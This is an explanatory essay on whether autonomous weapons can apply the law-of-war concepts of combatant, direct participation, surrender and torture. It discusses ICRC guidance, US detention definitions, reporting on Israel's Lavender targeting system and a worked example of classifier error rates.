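# Can autonomous weapons apply the legal concepts of combatant, surrender and torture?

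## What must be decided before a person may lawfully be attacked?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight and how they must treat the people they hold. A soldier may lawfully kill one person but not another standing a few metres away. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Landmines, which are much older than artificial intelligence (AI), fit this definition, but armed forces are now building AI into targeting and widening the range of things such weapons may strike. If those targets include people, either the software or somebody relying on it has to apply concepts such as combatant and surrender, which lawyers wrote for human readers. The ban on torture belongs to another part of the same law and governs how people treat those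 in their power, not how they choose targets.

### The law and where it comes from

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation founded in 1863, initiated the main treaties of international humanitarian law and publishes guides to them. According to its guide *What Is International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), the rules bind every side equally, whoever started the war. The United Nations Charter separately regulates whether a state has the right to go to war.

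The core treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified. They protect people who are not taking part in the fighting or no longer can: wounded and sick soldiers on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. The rules on how to fight developed separately and are known as the "Hague" rules. Additional Protocol I of 1977 merged them with the "Geneva" rules, which the International Law Association's American Branch (2016) counts among the Protocol's most important developments. The Protocol therefore covers almost everything an attacker must decide about a target. It has 175 parties, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it.

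The United States is still bound by many of these rules because they also exist as customary law, meaning general practice that states accept as law. In principle, custom binds all states, as well as armed groups that are parties to a conflict. The ICRC published a large study of customary law in 2005, and its lawyers cite a customary counterpart for each of the Protocol's main targeting rules.

Which rules apply also depends on who is fighting. In an international armed conflict, one or more states use force against another state. In a non-international one, a government fights an organised armed group, or such groups fight each other, and the violence must reach a certain intensity; riots do not count. The ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* treats armed conflict as a state of fact, which exists whether or not the parties declare war or admit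 to it. In 2024 the ICRC counted more than 120 armed conflicts, most of them non-international. This makes the law somewhat harder to program, because the treaty definition of a combatant is in Additional Protocol I, which covers international conflicts. In most of today's wars, the attacker has fewer treaty rules to apply (chiefly Article 3, common to all four Geneva Conventions, and sometimes Additional Protocol II) and also relies on customary law.

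### The order of the questions

Article 57 of Protocol I (text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) sets out an attacker's duties. The main ones fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian and that no other provision of the Protocol forbids the attack. They must choose their weapons and methods to limit harm to civilians, and refrain from attacking if the attack would cause too much of it. These duties can be arranged as four questions. The Protocol does not number them, and a soldier under fire may answer all four in a second or two, but their order matters because a wrong answer to an early question makes the later ones irrelevant.

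Suppose a sniper sees a man with a rifle beside a farmhouse. The sniper must decide whether the man is a combatant or a civilian who is taking part in the fighting. Under Article 43 of the Protocol, combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, other than medical personnel and chaplains. Everyone else is a civilian, and in case of doubt the sniper must treat the man as one. Civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The rifle alone does not show that the man is doing so, since people in the countryside own rifles for other reasons. The ICRC's main legal paper on the subject, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. An observer could see exactly the same movements whatever the thief's purpose, but his legal protection depends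 on it. He remains protected if he means to sell the weapons for himself. If he means to help the other side, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and soldiers may attack him for as long as that lasts.

If the man is a fighter, the sniper must still decide whether he is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), meaning captured, surrendering, or incapacitated by wounds or sickness. Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as being in that condition, so an honest failure to notice is not always an excuse. The protection lasts only while the person abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. The ICRC points out that a lawful target may become a protected person within seconds, so the sniper's judgment from a minute ago may no longer be correct.

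The sniper must also consider the people in the farmhouse. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The fighter's own death does not count as part of that harm. The sniper has to estimate both the harm and the advantage before he fires, and a court must later judge him by what he could reasonably have expected. The ICRC counts indirect harm if it was reasonably foreseeable, but does not count speculative advantage. The treaty does not specify how much civilian harm a given advantage can justify, so it leaves much to the judgment of the person deciding whether to attack.

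Finally, the sniper must consider how to make the attack less dangerous to the family indoors. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to avoid, or at least minimize, civilian harm. They may involve the choice of weapon, angle or timing, or giving a warning. Here the obvious precaution is to wait until the man walks away from the house. Feasibility depends on military as well as humanitarian considerations, so the sniper need not wait if the man is about to open fire on the sniper's unit.

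Precautions come last in this order only because they presuppose a target. The duty to take care applies throughout the operation. Under Article 57, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The sniper, for example, keeps watching his target and can still decide not to fire.

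### From activation to strike

The ICRC defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure features of the surroundings such as heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. A mechanism or a program compares these readings with a target profile, which is the general pattern that triggers the weapon. The profile might be the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, or the vehicle's shape together with its speed and direction. When the readings match the profile, the weapon strikes.

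None of this requires artificial intelligence. In a simple anti-personnel mine, the sensor is a pressure plate and the profile is anything heavy enough to press it, so a farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier can. Close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, also fit the definition or have modes that do. So do active protection systems, which shoot down projectiles aimed at a tank, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until something matches their profile.

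Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly kept such weapons within narrow limits. The ICRC reports that they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Target profiles are better suited to these conditions. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature of a particular enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. One that responds to the kind of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over may well strike the same model of truck with a fleeing family in it. A submarine is always military by nature, but the truck is military only while soldiers are using it, and its outline is the same after they get out.

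The person who activates the weapon chooses the target profile, the area and the length of time, but not who or what will trigger the strike, and probably will not know. The four questions therefore have to be answered earlier, at activation. On the ICRC's reading, the user must be satisfied at that point that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

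The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether an "attack" with an autonomous weapon begins when a person switches it on or only when something triggers its sensors. The ICRC argues for activation, because human beings must make the legal assessments and none need be involved after that point. It also cites as precedent the treaty rules on mines, under which several duties that usually attach to attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. The argument seems sound as far as it goes, but it requires a commander to judge at activation whether targets will still be lawful when the weapon strikes. A commander can reasonably predict whether a column of tanks will still be a military objective in an hour, but not whether a particular man will have surrendered by then.

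The ICRC concludes that the rules call for an assessment of a particular person, place and moment, and that a general profile cannot provide one. It has campaigned since 2021 for a treaty banning autonomous weapons aimed at people, so it is arguing a position in its paper. States disagree on how much of that position already follows from existing law.

The definition of an autonomous weapon is much less contentious. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) describe a "standard view" that nearly matches the wording of the US Department of Defense, for which an autonomous weapon is one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts if the operator can override it. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad because it includes decades-old missile interceptors, landmines and, read literally, a trained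 attack dog. Narrower definitions also have problems. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. In 2026 a group of government experts meeting under a United Nations weapons convention agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, which adds that the system must be capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. As Lundgren and Wood object, this hardly narrows the definition, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. The broad definition is adequate for asking whether a machine can apply legal concepts to people, because it picks out the weapons for which no human being looks at the particular target before the strike.

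Two other technologies are easy to confuse with autonomous weapons. A decision support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who decides on the attack. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists it separately from autonomous weapons and describes separate risks, including that people rely too heavily on the software's output. A remotely piloted drone is an aircraft whose crew sits somewhere else. Such aircraft are now central to many military operations, according to the ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) on drones, but distance does not make them autonomous. If a person watching a video feed picks out the man by the farmhouse and fires, that person can ask all four questions about him. A drone also does not become an autonomous weapon by steering itself or by "locking on" to a target that somebody has already chosen. The category depends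 on who or what selects the target and triggers the strike, and a single aircraft may change category when its operator changes the mode.

### A status, a message and an act

The legal concepts a machine would have to apply differ in kind, and sensors are worse suited to some than to others.

Being a combatant is mostly a matter of status. A soldier has that status because he belongs to an armed force, and he keeps it while he is asleep, eating or driving to the rear. An attacker does not need to know what he is thinking. Membership often has outward signs, such as a uniform or a military vehicle, which a sensor can at least detect. But a civilian loses protection through conduct, and the example of the weapons thief shows that judging conduct can depend heavily on motive.

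Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so whoever or whatever is attacking must be able to recognise that intention. The attacker cannot learn of it from a uniform or from a list drawn up beforehand. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands. His movements may look to a sensor much like those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire.

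The ICRC's *Prohibition and punishment of torture and other forms of ill-treatment* (2014) defines torture by the severity of the pain or suffering, the intention to inflict it, and a purpose such as obtaining information. The ban is absolute. It belongs with the duty to treat humanely anyone in a party's power, which Droege (2007) places at the core of the law of armed conflict, and it applies to detention and interrogation more than to targeting. A soldier who tortures prisoners is a lawful target because he is a soldier, not because of the torture. Under the Protocol, civilians lose protection from attack only by participating directly in hostilities, and torture is not a separate ground. Being in the enemy's power is enough to make attacking a prisoner unlawful, whether or not he is being tortured.

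## Can software tell who is an enemy combatant?

Combatant status should be easier to automate than surrender, because armies dress their members alike and a soldier who belongs to one now will almost certainly still belong to it in an hour. Between two regular armies, software could probably identify combatants correctly most of the time. But in most of today's wars at least one side fights without uniforms, so an attacker has to work out what a person does for an armed group or is doing at that moment. Governments and the ICRC disagree about which activities make a person a lawful target, so programmers have no agreed test to implement.

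### Regular armies

Under Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, a party's armed forces include every organised force, group or unit under a command responsible to that party. Their members, apart from medics and chaplains, are combatants. Combatants have a right to fight, so an enemy who captures them must normally treat them as prisoners of war and cannot try them merely for fighting. In exchange, enemy soldiers may attack them at any time unless they are *hors de combat*.

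Article 50 defines civilians only by exclusion, as everyone who is neither in the armed forces nor part of a *levée en masse*. A *levée en masse* consists of inhabitants of unoccupied territory who spontaneously take up arms as an invader approaches, without time to organise. Civilians need not wear or carry anything in particular, so they have no common signature, and a sensor can only detect, or fail to detect, signs that someone is a combatant.

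Article 44 of Additional Protocol I obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they are attacking or preparing to attack. In situations where a fighter cannot do so, he keeps his combatant status if he carries his arms openly during the engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for it. This exception was intended mainly for guerrillas, and the Reagan administration gave it as one of its reasons for not ratifying the Protocol. A fighter who breaks even this rule loses the right to be a prisoner of war, but he does not become a civilian. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) explains that it would make no sense to give irregular forces the protection of civilians merely because they had failed to look different from them. This creates a difficulty for a machine, which can treat a uniform as good evidence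 that someone is a combatant but can infer little from the lack of one.

Image-recognition software can pick out a uniform, a rifle or an armband in a camera image, at least at moderate range in decent light, but other parts of the definition are not visible. Domestic law generally determines who belongs to a regular army, and the guidance treats membership as ending when a soldier leaves active duty and returns to civilian life. A man discharged last month who still wears his army jacket is therefore a civilian. Police officers in many countries carry rifles and wear camouflage, but they are combatants only if the state has incorporated their unit into its armed forces. An army medic wears the same uniform as the rest of the unit, plus an armband with a red cross or red crescent, and may carry a light weapon to defend himself and his patients. If mud or the camera angle hides the armband,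 an armed medic looks like any other armed soldier.

Better cameras would help with the medic but not with the discharged soldier or the policeman, because the missing facts are in personnel files and government notices. A human sniper cannot see those facts either. The gaps matter a good deal more in a city than along a front line from which civilians have fled, where nearly everyone in enemy uniform is a combatant.

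Article 50 also establishes a presumption of civilian status in case of doubt. A programmer could implement this literally by making "civilian" the default output and requiring a set amount of evidence to change it. That amount is hard to choose, because the Protocol gives no figure and the ICRC's 2025 paper on autonomous weapons refers only to "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack".

The United States was slow to accept any presumption of this kind. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017), an article by a US Marine Corps lawyer writing in a personal capacity, quotes the statement in the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* that customary law contains no such presumption. The department changed its position in July 2023. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they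 are lawful targets.

An army could also weaken the presumption without rejecting it. Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that scrutinises weapons, described how in a 2019 policy note. If a weapon's software cannot tell soldiers from civilians, its users can order everybody out of an area and let the weapon attack whoever is still there. People who stayed behind, or who went back to feed their animals, would then in effect have to show that they were not targets, even though Article 50 puts the burden on the attacker.

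### Fighters without uniforms

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, but no treaty defines "direct part". The ICRC held five expert meetings on the question between 2003 and 2008, which ended without consensus. The guidance it published in 2009 is therefore its own reading and is not legally binding, though most later discussion starts from it. Under the guidance, an act is direct participation only if it passes three tests, known as threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus.

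The threshold of harm concerns what the act is likely to do. Any harm to a party's military operations or capacity is enough, however small, even if nobody gets hurt. Clearing the enemy's mines and tapping its high command's telephones both meet the threshold. If the act has no military effect, it must be likely to cause death, injury or destruction. Cutting off a town's water may be a crime, but it is not direct participation if it has no effect on the military.

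Direct causation means that the harm must follow from the act in one causal step, or that the act must be an integral part of a specific operation that causes the harm in one step. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. Soldiers may still attack the second truck, but they must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm when they judge proportionality. A lookout at an ambush participates directly even if the ambush would have worked without him, whereas a cook who feeds the fighters does not, even though they need food to fight. Planting a home-made bomb is also direct participation. The ICRC's view is that assembling the bomb in a workshop is not, but the experts were divided on that.

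Belligerent nexus means that the act must be specifically designed to support one party by harming another. Refugees crowding a road keep their protection even if they hold up an armoured column for hours, but villagers who block the same road so that insurgents can get away may lose theirs. Under the guidance, there is also no belligerent nexus when a civilian shoots at soldiers to stop them looting her house, because she is defending herself.

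Software could partly apply the first two tests. Given a map of the front and the truck's route, it could distinguish a trip to a firing position from a trip to the port, though it would still have to infer what the truck was carrying. Belligerent nexus is harder. The weapons thief in the ICRC's example makes the same movements whether he means to sell the rifles or take them to the enemy, and soldiers may attack him only in the second case. A program that receives only his movements must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Sharper images would not help, because they would not show what he intends to do with the rifles.

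The law does not require mind-reading here, however. The 2009 guidance separates belligerent nexus from subjective intent: what counts is the objective purpose of the act, as somebody could reasonably perceive it from verifiable facts. The experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably establish a civilian's motives in a split-second decision. (There are rare exceptions in which the mind does matter. A driver who has no idea that there is a remote-controlled bomb in his car remains protected.)

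The machine lacks context about the thief, but an army can collect some of it. If a surveillance drone follows his van for two hours and films it unloading at an enemy position, the footage is good evidence of what the theft was for, and software might process it as well as a person could. But a weapon that strikes as soon as its sensors match a profile would strike before that evidence was collected. If no further evidence turns up, the presumption protects the thief.

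Software would also have to judge when participation starts and ends. Under the guidance, participation includes preparing for a specific attack, travelling to it and returning. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for tomorrow's raid counts, even if nobody has yet picked the target. Participation ends when the person has put the weapon away and gone back to doing something else. A farmer who fires on a patrol at dawn, hides his rifle and is back in his field by eight regains civilian protection. The authorities may arrest and try him, but soldiers may not attack him as a fighter. This is known as the "revolving door" of civilian protection. The ICRC defends it as part of the law's design because, in its view, even repeated participation does not allow a reliable prediction of what a civilian will do next. That reasoning is relevant to any software that rates people by their records.

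The revolving door does not apply to members of organised armed groups. A person whose lasting role in such a group is to take a direct part in hostilities has what the ICRC calls a *continuous combat function*. He ceases to be a civilian, and the other side may attack him at any time, even when he is asleep at home, until he gives up the role. He may have this function before he ever fires a shot, if the group has recruited, trained and equipped him for it. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists, and people who smuggle or make weapons outside specific operations generally do not have it. As evidence of the function, the ICRC accepts uniforms, distinctive signs, certain weapons, or a pattern of repeated fighting for the group. It rejects "abstract affiliation, family ties" and anything else prone to error or abuse.

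Some governments want a wider category. Krebsbach thinks the ICRC's approach gives armed groups an unfair advantage. A supply clerk in a state's army is a combatant, whom the enemy may attack at any time, but the ICRC considers a clerk doing the same job for an armed group a civilian until he does something that passes the three tests. Krebsbach would instead look at the totality of the circumstances and treat a person as a target if he does for the group, formally or continuously, what a soldier would do for a state.

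The American manual is also broader than the ICRC's guidance. It counts acts that contribute effectively and substantially to the enemy's ability to "conduct or sustain combat operations", and Krebsbach himself wonders how much "sustain" could cover. Israel's Supreme Court took another approach in 2006. It treated members of independent Palestinian armed groups as civilians, but held that a person who has made such a group his "home" and carries out a chain of attacks loses his immunity for the whole chain, including the short rests between attacks.

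The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, and the ICRC uses a version of it to explain why full-time fighters should not benefit from the revolving door. But a state's supply clerk wears a uniform and appears on a payroll, so including him in the category adds few mistakes. An armed group's supply clerk often looks like anyone else, so widening the category to include him adds more people whom an attacker can identify only by inference.

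If a man regularly brings food and ammunition to an armed group, the ICRC's reading allows soldiers to attack him only during deliveries that form part of the fighting, while Krebsbach's allows them to attack him even when he is asleep. Even if a system had perfect information about him, a government would have to choose between these readings before anyone could say whether the system's output was correct.

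New technology also strains the tests. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, imagine a civilian hacker who gives a team of AI agents a broad goal, switches them on and leaves. The agents then find and exploit weaknesses in the enemy's systems. The hacker's act does not cause the harm in one step, because the agents decide what to do after he leaves, and no other human takes part in the operation. Under the ICRC's tests he therefore counts as an indirect contributor, like a weapons researcher. Saito and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rule, which is to cover civilians who personally take part in hostilities. Someone who lays a mine participates directly even if he has left by the time it explodes.

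### The American label

"Enemy combatant" is not a category in the Geneva Conventions. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1942, in a case about German saboteurs who had come ashore from submarines. It came into regular legal use only after the attacks of September 2001, when the Bush administration wanted to hold people captured in Afghanistan and elsewhere without treating them as prisoners of war or ordinary criminal suspects.

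In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, decided in June 2004, the Supreme Court considered the case of Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan. The lead opinion noted that the government had never given any court its full criteria for calling someone an enemy combatant. For that case, the government used a narrow definition that covered a person who was part of or supporting hostile forces in Afghanistan and who had also engaged in an armed conflict against the United States there. The government could detain such a person, but a citizen was entitled to know the factual basis for the classification and to dispute it before a neutral decision-maker.

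Nine days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, signed an order setting up tribunals to review the detainees at Guantánamo Bay. His looser definition covered anyone who was "part of or supporting" the Taliban, al-Qaeda or associated forces, and no longer required the person to have fought. Three officers heard each case, starting from a rebuttable presumption in favour of the government's evidence. That December a federal judge asked whether the definition would cover an elderly woman in Switzerland who gave money to what she believed was a charity for Afghan orphans but was really a front for al-Qaeda. The government's lawyer said that it could. Giving that money would not make her a lawful target, whether or not it justified detaining her.

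Congress then needed a definition for another purpose, to settle who could stand trial before a military commission. The Military Commissions Act of 2006 used the term "unlawful enemy combatant", for people who had engaged in hostilities or had purposefully and materially supported them and who were not lawful combatants. It also covered anyone whom a tribunal had already found to be one. In June 2007 two military judges dismissed the charges against Omar Khadr and Salim Hamdan, because the tribunals had found them to be enemy combatants but had never found them to be *unlawful* ones. (Both prosecutions later resumed.)

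In March 2009 the Obama administration stopped using the label "enemy combatant" to justify detention at Guantánamo, and said that support for the enemy was grounds for detention only if it was substantial. Later that year a new Military Commissions Act replaced the term with "unprivileged enemy belligerent". The new term covered people who had engaged in hostilities, had purposefully and materially supported them, or had been part of al-Qaeda at the time of the alleged offence. An earlier tribunal's finding was no longer enough by itself to establish a person's status.

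The United States used all these definitions to decide whom it could detain or try. Suppose an engineer in 2005 had used the tribunals' findings to train a program to recognise enemy combatants. The program would have treated "supporting" as fighting, because the order did. By 2007 military judges were refusing to accept the same findings even as a basis for a trial, and by 2009 the government had given up the label. Even if the program had matched the tribunals' findings almost perfectly, that would have shown nothing about whom soldiers could attack. Everyone in its training data was also a prisoner, and attacking prisoners is unlawful.

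### Lavender

Armies now have far more data about people than the tribunals did. The most detailed public account of software that sorts a whole population into fighters and others is about Lavender, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza. Lavender is closer to a decision support system and is not an autonomous weapon, because people order and carry out the strikes. The army objects to much of what journalists have written about it.

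The main source is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023 and worked with the Lavender system. They said the army had previously reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, and intelligence staff spent a long time building the case against each one. After the Hamas attack of October 7, which killed around 1,200 people, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, many of whom Israeli intelligence had never tracked, so the army turned to automation to find them.

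According to the officers, Lavender draws on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looks for the same characteristics in everyone else. It then rates almost every resident from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. The officers did not give a full list of the characteristics, but a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. Its examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These are signs of association or caution, not acts of fighting, and it is difficult to see how they could establish a continuous combat function without a lot of other evidence.

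At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The total varied with the rating the army required. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran short, and that under broader definitions the system flagged police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers because the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Lavender also flagged relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

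The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then authorised sweeping use of the lists. For suspected junior militants, B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. This check could not catch a man who had been wrongly flagged. The army often struck these men at home at night, and two of the officers said that in the first weeks it accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

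Some of the officers defended the statistical method. B. trusted it more than he trusted soldiers who had just lost friends. Another officer argued that an army at war has no time to build a case against every junior fighter, so it has to accept a margin of error.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this. In an account of its data tools published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups (IDF, 2024). The IDF says a person's inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for identifying him as a target. By its account, a trained analyst must make the identification, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In a reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF also denied using artificial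 intelligence to identify members of armed groups or predict who belongs to one, and rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The army is largely describing its rules, while the officers are describing what they did in the first weeks of the war, when people may well have cut corners. But they also disagree about what the software is. The army describes a database that cross-references files, and the officers describe a system that rates every resident from 1 to 100.

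There is some evidence on this point besides the unnamed officers' accounts. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks them, and applies a threshold, and he said the army had used it in May 2021. He stressed that people make the decisions. The lecture makes it hard to accept the claim that the army does not try to predict who is a militant, but it does not prove that Lavender is the system he described or that officers skipped their checks in 2023.

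Human Rights Watch (2024) also describes Lavender as assigning suspicion to people and calls its ratings risky. In an NZ Herald report based on more than a dozen interviews, some insiders said automation made it easier to produce large numbers of targets quickly, including low-level militants. Neither source confirms the 90 percent or the 20 seconds, which come only from the officers' accounts.

### What an error rate means

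Even if the 90 percent figure is right, it is easy to misread. People use "90 percent accurate" to mean that a classifier identifies 90 percent of fighters, that 90 percent of the people it flags are fighters, or that it classifies 90 percent of all people correctly. These numbers can be very different when fighters are rare.

Suppose 1,000,000 people live in an area and 2 percent of them, or 20,000, are fighters. A classifier correctly flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else.

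| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 19,600 | 37,600 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 960,400 | 962,400 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier correctly labels almost 98 percent of the population, but only 18,000 of the 37,600 people it flags, or about 48 percent, are fighters. There are 49 civilians for every fighter, so even a small error rate among civilians means that many are wrongly flagged. The total of 37,600 is close to the number reported for Lavender only by coincidence, and the example is not an estimate for Gaza.

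In general, if a share *p* of the population are fighters, the classifier catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of civilians, then the proportion of flagged people who really are fighters is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In this example, the proportion of flagged people who are fighters is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0196), or about 48 percent. To raise it to 90 percent while still identifying 18,000 fighters, the classifier could wrongly flag only 2,000 of the 980,000 civilians. Its error rate among civilians would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent.

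The same classifier would do much better where fighters made up a larger share of the population. If one person in five were a fighter, about 92 percent of those it flagged would be fighters. Results from a military test range or a trench line are therefore a poor guide to how well the software would work in a city. An army can also improve its results by using other intelligence to narrow down the population before the software rates anyone.

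Lowering the threshold catches more fighters but also flags more civilians. Suppose the army in the example wants more targets and lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 95 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilians. This adds 1,000 fighters and 29,400 civilians to the list, and only 28 percent of the people on it are now fighters. If B.'s account of the days when targets ran short is correct, the army B. described was making this kind of trade, though nobody outside it knows the numbers.

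The staff checked a sample of people Lavender had already flagged, so the reported 90 percent is the share of flagged people who were affiliated with Hamas, which is the プproportion that matters most to those on the list. It already reflects how rare fighters are, and applying the calculation above would count that rarity twice. If the figure held for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 of them had no affiliation with Hamas. Chance alone would not change the figure much. A sample of 300, for instance, has a margin of error of about three and a half percentage points either way. But the figure applies to the threshold in use when the staff took the sample, and a lower threshold would normally increase the share of civilians among those flagged.

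The larger doubt is whether the staff were checking for the right thing. They reportedly looked for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers. The IDF's rules require a target to be a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or a direct participant in hostilities. If the staff used "Hamas operative" as loosely as the training team reportedly did, they would have counted a civil defence worker on the list among the 90 percent that Lavender identified correctly.

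## Can a machine recognise surrender?

On land, a soldier usually surrenders by laying down his weapon and raising his hands. Current software can probably recognise this in clear video taken from nearby, although nobody appears to have published a test. It is less likely to interpret a gesture correctly when it is unusual, distant or false. In those cases, a human soldier would also use what he knows about the situation. Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones and ground robots many times since 2022, but as far as the reports show, people were operating those machines and decided what the gestures meant.

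### What counts as surrender

Under Article 41(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a surrendering soldier must make his intention clear and then neither fight nor try to escape, but the treaty does not specify how he must show it. The ICRC's online casebook lists raised hands, discarded weapons and a white flag, but adds "any other suitable fashion", so a programmer cannot work from a fixed list of gestures.

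*The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) examines what states tell their own soldiers and proposes a three-part test for surrender. The person must do something that clearly shows he no longer intends to take part in the fighting. It must be reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the other side to notice. He must also submit unconditionally to his captor's authority.

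A person who is surrendering must therefore make that clear. An attacker generally has no duty to offer the enemy a chance to surrender first, however hopeless the enemy's position. One exception is that people who parachute from an aircraft in distress must get a reasonable opportunity to surrender once they land in enemy territory. Retreating does not count as surrendering. In 1991, American forces kept attacking retreating Iraqi troops, and the Defense Department defended this to Congress by arguing that a retreating force remains dangerous.

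Whether a soldier is carrying a weapon does not reliably show whether he has surrendered. A soldier who has thrown away his rifle to run faster has not surrendered. But the official commentary on Article 41, which Buchan quotes, accepts that a soldier taken by surprise can surrender by raising his arms while still carrying his weapon.

States disagree about what a white flag means. Buchan found that manuals from Belgium, Cameroon, the Dominican Republic and France treat it as a sign of surrender. The United States tells its forces that it signals only a desire to negotiate, and manuals from Canada and Côte d'Ivoire warn that it does not necessarily mean surrender. The British manual gives the narrow meaning first, but adds that in practice a white flag shown by individual soldiers or a small party during an action has come to indicate surrender. An army could program its weapons to follow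 its own manual, but an enemy soldier waving the flag will be following what his own side taught him.

Even when everyone understands a white flag, it may not mean that everyone in the position is surrendering. At Goose Green, in the Falklands war of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they thought was a surrender. Argentine fire killed all three. The incident is still disputed, but apparently one group of Argentines was trying to surrender and another was not. If so, software that labelled the whole position either "surrendered" or "hostile" would have misclassified some of the soldiers.

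The second part of Buchan's test is whether a reasonable combatant would have noticed the surrender in the circumstances, which allows for the confusion of battle. In 1991 American tanks fitted with ploughs filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had been trying to surrender. An American report on the incident argued that a soldier who fights to the last possible moment takes the risk that his opponent may not see the signal or be able to halt the assault in time. A soldier attacking at speed in the dark may reasonably miss raised hands, but a commander who has the enemy pinned down has less excuse for missing them.

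### Feigned surrender

Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law obliges him to protect someone, intending to betray that belief. Article 37 of the Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing people this way, and gives feigned surrender as an example. The philosopher Sparrow (2015) explains in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* why the ban matters. If soldiers raise their hands and then shoot the people who come to take them prisoner, the other side will soon stop accepting surrenders, and those who really want to give up will die.

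Enemy soldiers can also exploit any simple visual rule by feigning surrender. If an army programmed a loitering munition never to strike anyone whose hands are raised, enemy soldiers would probably work this out within days. They would raise their hands whenever the munition approached and pick up their rifles when it had gone. Sparrow foresaw this trick and added that it might go unpunished, because nobody would find out unless the weapon recorded or transmitted its camera footage.

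Software designed to ignore raised hands from anyone who has already faked a surrender would have to establish that the first surrender was false, that these are the same people, and that they are faking again. Human soldiers face the same difficulty, and Sparrow accepts that they may sometimes attack people who appear to be surrendering, if it is reasonable to conclude that the surrender is a trick. He thinks that judgment is considerably harder than recognising the gesture.

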